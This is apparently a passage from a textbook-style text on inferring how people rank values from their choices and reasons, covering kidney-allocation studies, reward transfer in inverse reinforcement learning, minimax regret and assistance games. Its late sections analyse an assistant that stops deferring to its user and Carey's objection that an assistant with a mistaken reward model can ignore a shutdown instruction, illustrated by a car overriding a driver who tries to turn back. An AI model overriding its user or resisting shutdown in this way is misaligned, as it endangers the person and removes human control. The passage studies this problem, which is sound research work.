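Moral choices add a difficulty of their own, which is that people may answer the same question differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. One of the hard pairs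 was:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

In the larger of two experiments, the 52 people analysed chose A 53 per cent of the time. Most of this split came from differences between people, since each person gave their own more common answer 86 per cent of the time on average, where the lowest possible figure is 50 per cent. On the three easy pairs, people repeated their answers at least 99 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered consistently on all six pairs.

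People changed their answers more often when a weighted model gave the two patients similar totals, as a Boltzmann-rational person would. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair above, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The inconsistency in close decisions makes it harder to infer an order of values, because those decisions reveal the most about a person's weights.

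### Do the weights change too?

An unstable answer could come from noise around fixed weights or from weights that have changed. To investigate, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person made the same prediction for an average of 79.6 per cent of pairs.

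A model fitted to only 60 choices will contain errors even if the person chooses consistently. Boerstler and colleagues therefore simulated someone who always applied the same strict order of priorities, beginning with time on the waiting list. Models fitted to this simulated person's different sessions agreed on 88.6 per cent of pairs. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would also appear with a consistent chooser. The rest suggests that people's priorities shifted, although a real person's rule may be harder to fit than a strict order.

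Models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent of pairs, only about six percentage points less than models of the same person. This gap understates how much people differ, because the models of different people each used all of a person's sessions and so contained less error. The experiment shows how much predictions vary but does not test whether any person's inferred order was correct.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people, eight features and three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers then grouped participants by how steady their answers and the models of their sessions were. The 147 people who were steady on both came to rely more on the feature that already mattered most to them. Among the 153 who were unsteady on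 both, the importance of each feature kept changing.

A person who relies increasingly on one feature could have worked out what matters to them, or could be tired and looking for a quick way to finish. An assistant should probably adopt the later priorities in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but the two cases can produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of learning from choices alone and recommend asking people for their reasons.

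### The rules people describe

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), working on the same project, had already asked people for their reasons in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* They interviewed 20 people in the United States while each made three choices about which patient should get a kidney. One person compared years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close, which is a lexicographic order with a threshold. Another gave each patient points for their advantages and counted some advantages more than others, which is a weighted sum.

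Some rules fitted neither description. One participant valued time on the waiting list but would let a patient with a year to live go ahead of someone in less need who had waited ten years. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways, so no fixed set of weights could describe the rule. Half of the 20 participants used a threshold or otherwise transformed a feature, such as by considering whether a patient had dependants but not how many.

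People also made the same choice for different reasons. In one pair, taken from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, one patient had a dependant and would gain ten years of life, and the other had no dependants and would gain 20. One participant chose the first patient because that patient had waited longer, while another did so because ten years might be long enough for a child to grow up.

People who relied on the same feature could do so because of different values. Some counted waiting time because a long wait made the transplant more urgent, others because the patient had suffered longer on dialysis, and others because it seemed fair to serve people in turn. A large weight on waiting time therefore does not show whether urgency, compassion or fairness matters most to a person. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' assumption that everyone grounds a value in roughly the same way would fail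 here.

Many participants said that adding up weighted features came closest to what they had done, but they could say only which features counted for more, not by how much. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview. One first said that working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

Researchers can use the interviews to choose which rules to test, but three choices per person are too few to confirm that anyone followed the rule they described. Keswani and colleagues also noticed that people often confused their own way of deciding with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

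### Comparing an inferred order with a stated one

The larger kidney study came closer to an independent check. The 132 people who completed all five sessions ranked the eight features by their influence on the decisions. Keswani and colleagues compared this ranking with one inferred from the same people's choices. The inferred ranking ordered features by their Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. In a weighted sum, a feature contributes more if it has a larger weight or varies more between patients, so this method resembles the earlier one of multiplying each weight by a range.

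The stated and inferred orders differed by a similar amount for steady and unsteady participants. This does not show that the orders matched well, because the difference could be large in both groups.

Participants also rated how strongly each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the inferred importances among the people who answered most consistently, though the result had borderline statistical significance. Those people seemed to rely on very few features but reported that more mattered. Consistent choices therefore do not guarantee that inferred priorities will match the person's own account.

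When the values a model infers from a person's choices differ from those the person reports, either could be wrong. The model may have the wrong form, or the person may not know what influenced them. Comparing the two accounts is still useful because it can reveal a disagreement even when the model predicts the person's choices accurately.

### When choices and reasons conflict

Another approach is to use people's reasons in the inference itself. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, applied this approach to a 2020 survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them wrote at least one reason for their choices. Annotators labelled the values mentioned in the 3,229 reasons, and Liscio and colleagues analysed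 the five most common values.

They began with a table linking policies to values. They counted a value as relevant to a policy if it appeared in at least 20 of the reasons participants gave for that policy. The table below includes one of their examples of how a participant might divide the points.

| Policy | Points | Relevant values |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 10 | All five |
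| Residents do it themselves | 20 | All five |
| The market decides | 30 | Cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 20 | Cost-effectiveness, nature |
| Energy storage | 0 | Cost-effectiveness, nature, self-determination |
| Become a major energy supplier | 20 | Cost-effectiveness, nature, cooperation |

To rank the values from choices alone, Liscio and colleagues scored each value by adding up the points a person had given to the policies it was relevant to. Because the grounding made cost-effectiveness relevant to all six policies, it always scored 100 points and ranked first, or tied for first, however a person divided the points.

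They tried several ways of adding the written reasons. The simplest used the reasons only to break ties. Another let the reasons overrule the choices. If someone's reason for a policy mentioned a value, the method removed from that policy every unmentioned value that the choices had ranked above the mentioned one. Suppose the participant in the example mentioned only nature when explaining the points they gave to large-scale generation and to becoming a major supplier. The totals would change as follows.

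| Value | Choices alone | Reasons overrule choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Two short comments have moved nature from third place to first. Liscio and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. They expect people to mention the values that influenced a choice. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and it can be wrong. The participant may have left out cost because it seemed too obvious to mention.

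The reasons people give can also repeat the wording of the options. Of the 458 reasons that mentioned leadership, 349 were about the policy in which the municipality takes the lead. This is partly why leadership had the highest average rank when Liscio and colleagues used only the reasons. When they used only the choices, it was at the bottom with self-determination. A person who writes "the council should be in charge" may value leadership generally or may just be describing the policy.

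To check the rankings, two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. Where both evaluators agreed, a method that combined choices with reasons matched their judgements 2.64 times as often as a method that used choices alone. A method that used only reasons did almost as well as the combined one.

This check has several weaknesses. The evaluators agreed with each other on only 122 (45 per cent) of the 269 comparisons that both had made. They had read the participants' written reasons, which favours methods that use those reasons. The ranking from choices alone was a weak baseline because it put cost-effectiveness first for everybody. No participant said whether any ranking was right, though Liscio and colleagues say that asking them would be the most effective test.

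### What language models add

Reading thousands of written reasons takes time, so Liscio and colleagues trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to label the values in them. It scored 0.64 out of a maximum of 1 on a measure that penalises missing and incorrect labels. The researchers then ranked each participant's values twice, once with the model's labels and once with the human ones.

The difference between two rankings is 2 points for every pair of values in opposite orders plus 1 for every pair tied in only one ranking, so the maximum with five values is 20. Rankings from the model's labels differed from those based on human labels by 1.88 on average, roughly one reversed pair. The difference would probably be larger for new participants, because the model had been trained on the same reasons it labelled here. Even with human labels, rankings from choices alone differed from rankings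 from reasons alone by 8.0. In this survey, deciding whether to trust choices or reasons affected the order far more than the language model's mistakes did.

In the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, on half of everyone's choices and tested it on the rest. It predicted individuals' choices less accurately than small neural networks each trained on one person's choices. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which used choices about kidney patients, also found that models of individuals predicted better than models of groups. GPT-2's output was a choice between two patients, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it could have ranked a person's values.

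Both language models are small and old by the standards of 2026. A newer one would probably label reasons more accurately, but it would still need a rule for cases where a person's reasons and choices point to different values.

Liscio and colleagues proposed that a system should ask people about such conflicts, starting with those whose choices and reasons disagree most. To test this, they trained the language model in stages, using the existing human labels in place of participants' answers. Choosing people this way worked no better than choosing them at random. It tended to select people who had written very little, because a ranking based on one or two reasons consists mostly of ties and so differs greatly from a ranking based on choices. A large difference between the two rankings could mean that a person had conflicting priorities or that they had given too few reasons.

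## Acting when several value orders remain possible

A car can repeat its owner's usual drive home without inferring how she ranks her values. But when it has to recommend a route somewhere new, reward functions that fit her old choices equally well can assign the highest reward to different roads. The car then has to gather more information about her values or choose a route that limits the harm if its inference is wrong.

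### A reward learned under other odds

The commuter who books shared rides has this problem. Suppose the company sells off its fast cars, so every ride is now slow and comfortable. The bus is still worth 4 to her.

| What she cares about | Ride when half are fast | Ride when all are comfortable | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | 0 | Bus |
| Comfort | 5 | 10 | Ride |
| Both equally | 5 | 5 | Ride |

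Her old bookings fit every row, so they cannot tell an assistant whether she should keep booking.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition function changes for even one action in one state, some reward functions that fit the same behaviour have different optimal policies in the new setting. This holds for any behavioural model whose predictions do not change under S'-redistribution, which includes all three standard models. They prove the same for a new discount factor, unless the person's actions do not affect where she ends up.

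Even a tiny change in the odds can lead an assistant to choose wrongly. Suppose the commuter really gets 5 from either kind of car. A reward of −95 for a fast ride and 105 for a comfortable one also averages 5 at even odds, so it fits her bookings. If the chance of a fast ride rises to 51 per cent, the ride's value under this reward falls to 0.51 × (−95) + 0.49 × 105 = 3. An assistant using this reward would send her to the bus, although the ride is still worth 5 to her.

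Skalse and Abate also state the result using their measure of distance between reward functions. For any observed behaviour, there are two reward functions that both fit it but are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new setting, as far apart as a reward function and its negative.

Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around. The ground used to be slippery, so a step to the right was equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give 3 for moving straight right and 0 for each diagonal move. Another might give −3 for straight right and 3 for each diagonal move. Both average 1 for a step to the right. If moves to the left get the opposite amounts, both average −1 for a step to the left, so someone watching the agent on slippery ground cannot tell the two reward functions apart. On firm ground every step goes straight,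 so the agent goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

A distance of 1 describes the worst pair of reward functions that fit the choices. It does not mean that most pairs differ this much, or that a given method is likely to return a bad reward function. It also does not measure how much the person would lose in absolute terms, because it does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every fitting reward function, but advice that is usually right may still be possible.

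### When a learned reward carries over

Researchers have looked for conditions under which a learned reward can be trusted in new environments. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward function "disentangled" if it gives the same optimal policy as the true one under all the transition functions considered.

One way to get closer to this is to consider fewer reward functions. Skalse and Abate point out that if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, no two candidates differ by S'-redistribution, so their theorem about new transition functions no longer applies. If the reward is zero except on a single transition, no two candidates differ by potential shaping either. But these restrictions help only if the person's true reward function meets them. The commuter's reward function does not meet the first restriction, because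 her reward for booking depends on which car arrives.

Known value groundings are another restriction. They would rule out −95 for a fast ride, but they would not resolve the disagreement between speed and comfort in the table, since any reasonable list of values includes both.

Limiting the size of the rewards helps when the new setting resembles the old one. Suppose each kind of ride is worth between 0 and 10 to the commuter. The two values must still average 5, so if the chance of a fast ride becomes p, booking is worth between 10p and 10(1 − p). Both limits are above 4 when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Within that range, the assistant can tell her to book without knowing whether she prefers speed or comfort.

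Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for noisy choosers whose rewards depend on states and actions. The loss from using the learned reward in the new setting is at most

(2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ).

Here ε̂ is how far the observed behaviour falls short of the best behaviour under the learned reward, and D is the greatest distance between any two reward functions that the observer considers. The angle θ measures how much the set of reward changes that leave behaviour the same differs between the two settings. It is small when their transition functions are close. The constants η and σ depend on the decision rule and the environment.

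Rolland and colleagues showed that observing a person in two environments can remove the ambiguity if the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that Rolland and colleagues' condition is not enough when data are finite. In their counterexample, a person wants to be in one of two states, but her actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so the opposite reward fits nearly as well. A plan based on that reward does very badly in a third environment, where her actions matter. The first two environments therefore have to differ substantially, and halving the relevant angle between them roughly quadruples the bound on the loss.

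An observer who can choose the environments should therefore pick ones that reveal different things. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method that estimates how much the observer would learn from each environment, then requests a demonstration in the most informative one. They tested it on simulated experts in randomly generated decision processes with 20 states and five actions. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The ten training environments differed from one another either by similar amounts or unevenly.

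| How the method used the training environments | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most informative each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Took each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned a reward from only one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied the behaviour from only one | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing helped most when the environments differed unevenly. In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment did worse than plain copying, so a learned reward does not necessarily transfer better than copied behavior.

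In a second test with 100 random mazes, choosing a maze for each demonstration needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking the mazes in turn achieved with 100. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that cannot reach a goal wanders evenly, which shows that no other square attracts it.

More demonstrations do not help identify parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. Villin and colleagues prove that their method's loss in a new setting has two parts, one that shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations and one that remains however many there are. If the odds of a fast ride never vary, uncertainty about the commuter's preference between speed and comfort contributes to the second part.

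Better statistics cannot resolve the ambiguity either. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the old reward and the new plan together instead of one after the other, which makes the plan less sensitive to errors in the estimate. An experiment with simulated sepsis treatment supported their analysis. However, they first settle the ambiguity by fixing the average reward in each state, so the plan depends on that assumption being right.

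### One choice with the order unknown

A system sometimes has to act before the order of a person's values can be determined. Suppose the car's only data is that the driver took route 2 over route 1, and its model assumes that she makes no mistakes and adds up weighted scores. Her choice then implies that the ratio of her efficiency weight to her sustainability weight is below 8/3. Efficiency's share of the total weight, w, is therefore below 8/11, or about 0.727, so either value may still have the larger weight.

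The car must now choose between two new roads. The efficient one scores 0.5 higher on efficiency, and the green one scores 0.5 higher on sustainability. Counting only these advantages, the efficient road is worth 0.5w and the green road 0.5(1 − w).

| Efficiency's share w | Efficient road | Green road | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Green, by 0.5 |
| 0.364 | 0.182 | 0.318 | Green, by 0.136 |
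| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Tie |
| 0.727 | 0.364 | 0.136 | Efficient, by 0.227 |

Many IRL methods would return one share that fits, such as 0.6, and act on it. The car would then take the efficient road without indicating that its choice was close to a guess. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call such methods "best-case" because they work well if the chosen reward is the true one. The alternatives are to average over the possible rewards or to prepare for the worst of them.

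### Averaging over the possible weights

A Bayesian car gives each possible w a probability and picks the road with the highest average worth. If every w from 0 to 0.727 is equally likely, the average w is 0.364, and the green road has the highest average worth by 0.136. The car needs only the average w because the worth of each road changes in proportion to w. Lazzati and Metelli apply the same fact to whole policies, where planning with the average reward gives the policy with the lowest expected regret.

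Treating every w as equally likely favours some routes before the driver has chosen anything. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 gives a 48 per cent chance that route 2 is her favourite, 27 per cent for route 1 and 25 per cent for route 3. Lazzati and Metelli show that a popular uniform prior over reward functions has this bias in general, and they propose priors that make every policy equally likely in advance. The car has already seen the driver's choice, so only the way the prior spreads probability between 0 and 0.727 still matters, and the car cannot learn that from her choice.

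### Limiting the regret

Another approach, minimax regret, needs no probabilities. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use it to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The efficient road's regret is largest when w is 0, where it reaches 0.5. The green road's regret is largest when w is just under 0.727, where it is 0.227. Minimax regret therefore also picks the green road, and if its assumptions hold, the driver can lose at most 0.227.

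Regan and Boutilier also allow randomized policies. If the car took the efficient road with probability 5/16 and the green one otherwise, its expected regret would be at most 0.156. Randomizing may suit a system that makes many small choices, but a driver might find it hard to accept a car that chooses its road at random.

An older rule, maximin, picks the option with the highest worst-case total. It picks the green road here, but for a poor reason. Suppose both roads also pass through the same traffic jam, which lowers each road's efficiency score by 2. The differences between the roads stay the same, and so do the regrets. But the worst total is now −1.09 for the efficient road and −1.32 for the green one, so maximin switches to the efficient road. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it penalises a policy only when another would have done better under the same reward.

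Both averaging and minimax regret still depend on the units. If the observer records sustainability in units five times as large, the green road's advantage becomes 0.1 and the driver's past choice implies w < 0.348. The largest regret is then 0.100 for the efficient road and 0.109 for the green one, so minimax regret picks the efficient road. A uniform prior over the new shares also slightly favours it. Making the weights add up to 1 sets how much a loss to one possible driver counts against a loss to another, and changing the units changes that comparison. Calling either road the safe choice therefore requires a reason for the common scale, such as prices.

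### Asking only what the decision needs

The car could also ask the driver which of the two roads she prefers. Her answer would show whether w is above or below 0.5, which is all the car needs to know. With every w equally likely, there is a 31 per cent chance that the efficient road is better, and in those cases it is better by 0.114 on average. A perfect answer is worth about 0.31 × 0.114, or 0.036. That may not justify interrupting a meeting for one trip, but if the same choice will come up on 200 evenings, one answer is worth about 7.

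Some decisions can be made without asking a question. If the green road gained 1.5 on sustainability instead of 0.5, it would be better for every w below 0.75, which covers all the possible drivers. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure how far a set of observations is from settling a particular decision. Their measure, uninformativeness, is the smallest worst-case loss any choice can achieve. If the car does not choose at random, uninformativeness is 0.227 for the original pair of roads and zero for the modified pair. When it is too high, they recommend collecting more information or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

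Regan and Boutilier tested how much a system needs to ask. Their system asked simulated users whether the reward for one action in one state was at least a given number. One strategy always asked about the most uncertain reward. Another focused on rewards that could affect the current best plan or its strongest alternative.

In random decision processes with 50 unknown rewards, the second strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, while 68 per cent of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. The first strategy left only 16 per cent of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the second strategy asked about only 12 per cent of the rewards and brought regret almost to zero.

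A system can therefore know exactly what to do while knowing little about the person's reward, and perhaps nothing about the order of her values. It can skip the remaining questions only as long as the decision stays the same, since the best choice in a new environment may depend on rewards it never asked about. Simulated users also answer without error, whereas real people are least consistent in close decisions, though a wrong answer also does the least harm there. If w is 0.52, choosing the wrong road loses the driver only 0.02.

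### Instructions as evidence

A system can also misread weights that a person states outright. Suppose an engineer programs the car with weights of 2 and 1 after testing it on the three original routes. Any ratio between 0.33 and 2.67 would have produced the same choice in that test, so the engineer could not have learned from it that 2 and 1 were poor weights.

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats a stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes the designer chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. In other environments, the system considers every reward function that would have done about as well in the original ones, and plans cautiously. In their example, a designer specifies a reward for crossing terrain without thinking of lava. A robot that took the reward literally might walk through lava,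 while one that remained uncertain about the true reward would go around it.

This caution works only when there is a fallback known to be acceptable. The car can avoid an unfamiliar mountain pass if a familiar road is open, but if both roads are new, it cannot choose between them by caution alone.

### Assistance games

In the methods so far, the person acts or answers and the system draws conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already combined these steps in 2016 in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now often called an assistance game. In this game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The assistant's best strategy may be to act, watch or ask, whichever has the highest expected reward.

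The person also has a reason to choose in a way that teaches the observer her values. Suppose the driver's w is 0.6. With all three routes open she does best on route 2, but that choice leaves open the possibility that sustainability comes first. If she takes route 1 once, she loses 0.14. The car will then choose the efficient road from the new pair, which saves her 0.1 each time, so by the second time she has gained more than she lost. An observer that assumed she was simply taking her best route would overestimate w, whereas one that knew she might be teaching could allow for that.

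Solving such games is hard because the assistant has to plan for everything the person might want, and most studies have considered only a few possible reward functions. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *AssistanceZero* (2025), trained an assistant to help a simulated person build structures in the video game Minecraft. Only the person could see the target structure, which was one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. On structures not used in training, the assistant did 27 per cent of the building. It helped more than an assistant trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

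This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully while a vast number of goals remain possible. It is weaker evidence that an assistant can do so when the uncertainty is about values, because each block the person places is fairly direct evidence of the target, while a choice of road may be no evidence of which value comes first.

### Why uncertainty can make a system defer

An uncertain assistant has a reason to let the person overrule it. Suppose the car proposes the green road and the driver can veto it. If she always knows which road is better for her, letting her decide is worth the same 0.036 as a perfect answer. But if the car were certain that w was below 0.5, her veto would be worth nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this argument in 2017 with a model of a robot that can let a person switch it off.

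The car's incentive to defer also depends on the driver's judgement. Suppose she picks the wrong road with some fixed probability, whatever her w. The two roads differ by 0.207 on average, so deferring loses an average of 0.207 times that probability, while taking the green road without asking loses an average of 0.036. By the car's own calculation, it should stop deferring once it estimates that she is wrong more than about 17 per cent of the time.

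This is a problem if the car's list of possible values leaves out the true ones. Suppose it considers only efficiency and sustainability, but the driver cares most about safety. Until now the greener road has always been the safer one, so she has always taken it, and the car has become almost certain that w is close to 0. One icy evening the greenest road crosses a mountain pass. The pass is the best route under every value of w that the car still considers likely, so it does not ask her. If she tries to turn back, the car will probably treat this as one of her rare mistakes, because hundreds of earlier choices support its estimate.

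Ryan Carey raised this objection in 2018, showing that an assistant with a mistaken model of the person's rewards can ignore an instruction to shut down. More data make the problem worse, because they reduce the car's uncertainty without adding safety to its list. Minimax regret doesn't solve the problem either, because its guarantee covers only the rewards under consideration. Lazzati and Metelli's robust method likewise assumes that the true reward is among those that fit the data.

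If the driver keeps making choices that no w explains well, the car should suspect that its list of values is incomplete. But it would have had no such warning before the icy evening, because until then sustainability predicted her choices perfectly. A veto that works regardless of what the car has inferred would have protected her, though it would also have let her make some real mistakes.

### The cost of a wrong strict order

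The calculation with w also leaves out drivers who use a strict order or a threshold. For example, a driver may put efficiency first but treat gaps smaller than 0.4 as ties. She took route 2 because the efficiency gap was only 0.3, but the new roads differ by 0.5, so she would take the more efficient one. The 0.227 limit on regret does not apply to her.

Drivers with a strict order of values are hard to include in the average, because a strict order gives no single total. The car could approximate a driver who puts efficiency strictly first by giving her weights of 1,000 and 1. If the car gave her a probability of 1 per cent, she would add 10 to the average weight on efficiency, while all the ordinary drivers together would add less than 1. The car would then behave almost as if efficiency came strictly first, despite being 99 per cent sure that it did not. Scaling her weights to add up to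 1 prevents this, but the car would then treat her strict priority as a mild one.

If the car instead commits to one order, a strict one is riskier than a weighted one. Suppose the driver's true weights are 0.3 on efficiency and 0.7 on sustainability. One car has these weights reversed, and another ranks efficiency strictly first. Each can switch to a road that is 1 worse on efficiency but better on sustainability by the amount in the first column. The other columns show what the driver loses if the car fails to switch when it should.

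| Gain in sustainability | Loss with reversed weights | Loss with the strict order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 0 | 34.7 |

Both cars rank the wrong value first. The car with reversed weights accepts any gain above 2.33, so its loss per unit of efficiency stays below 1.34. The strict car refuses every gain, however large, so its loss has no limit. A hospital that applied the inferred order for liver transplants as a strict rule would run the same risk.

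Weights can also misrepresent a person whose order is strict. If she puts efficiency first and the car uses weights of 100 and 1, it will give up to 0.01 units of efficiency for each unit of sustainability. That error is small for travel time. If her top value is safety, however, small risks add up over thousands of trips, and she may regard each risk as a violation of her priorities.

A car that uses a strict order can reduce the danger by asking the driver before it rejects a road that is slightly worse on her top value but far better on everything else. A wrong order does the most harm in these cases, and if she accepts the road, the car learns that her priority is not absolute.
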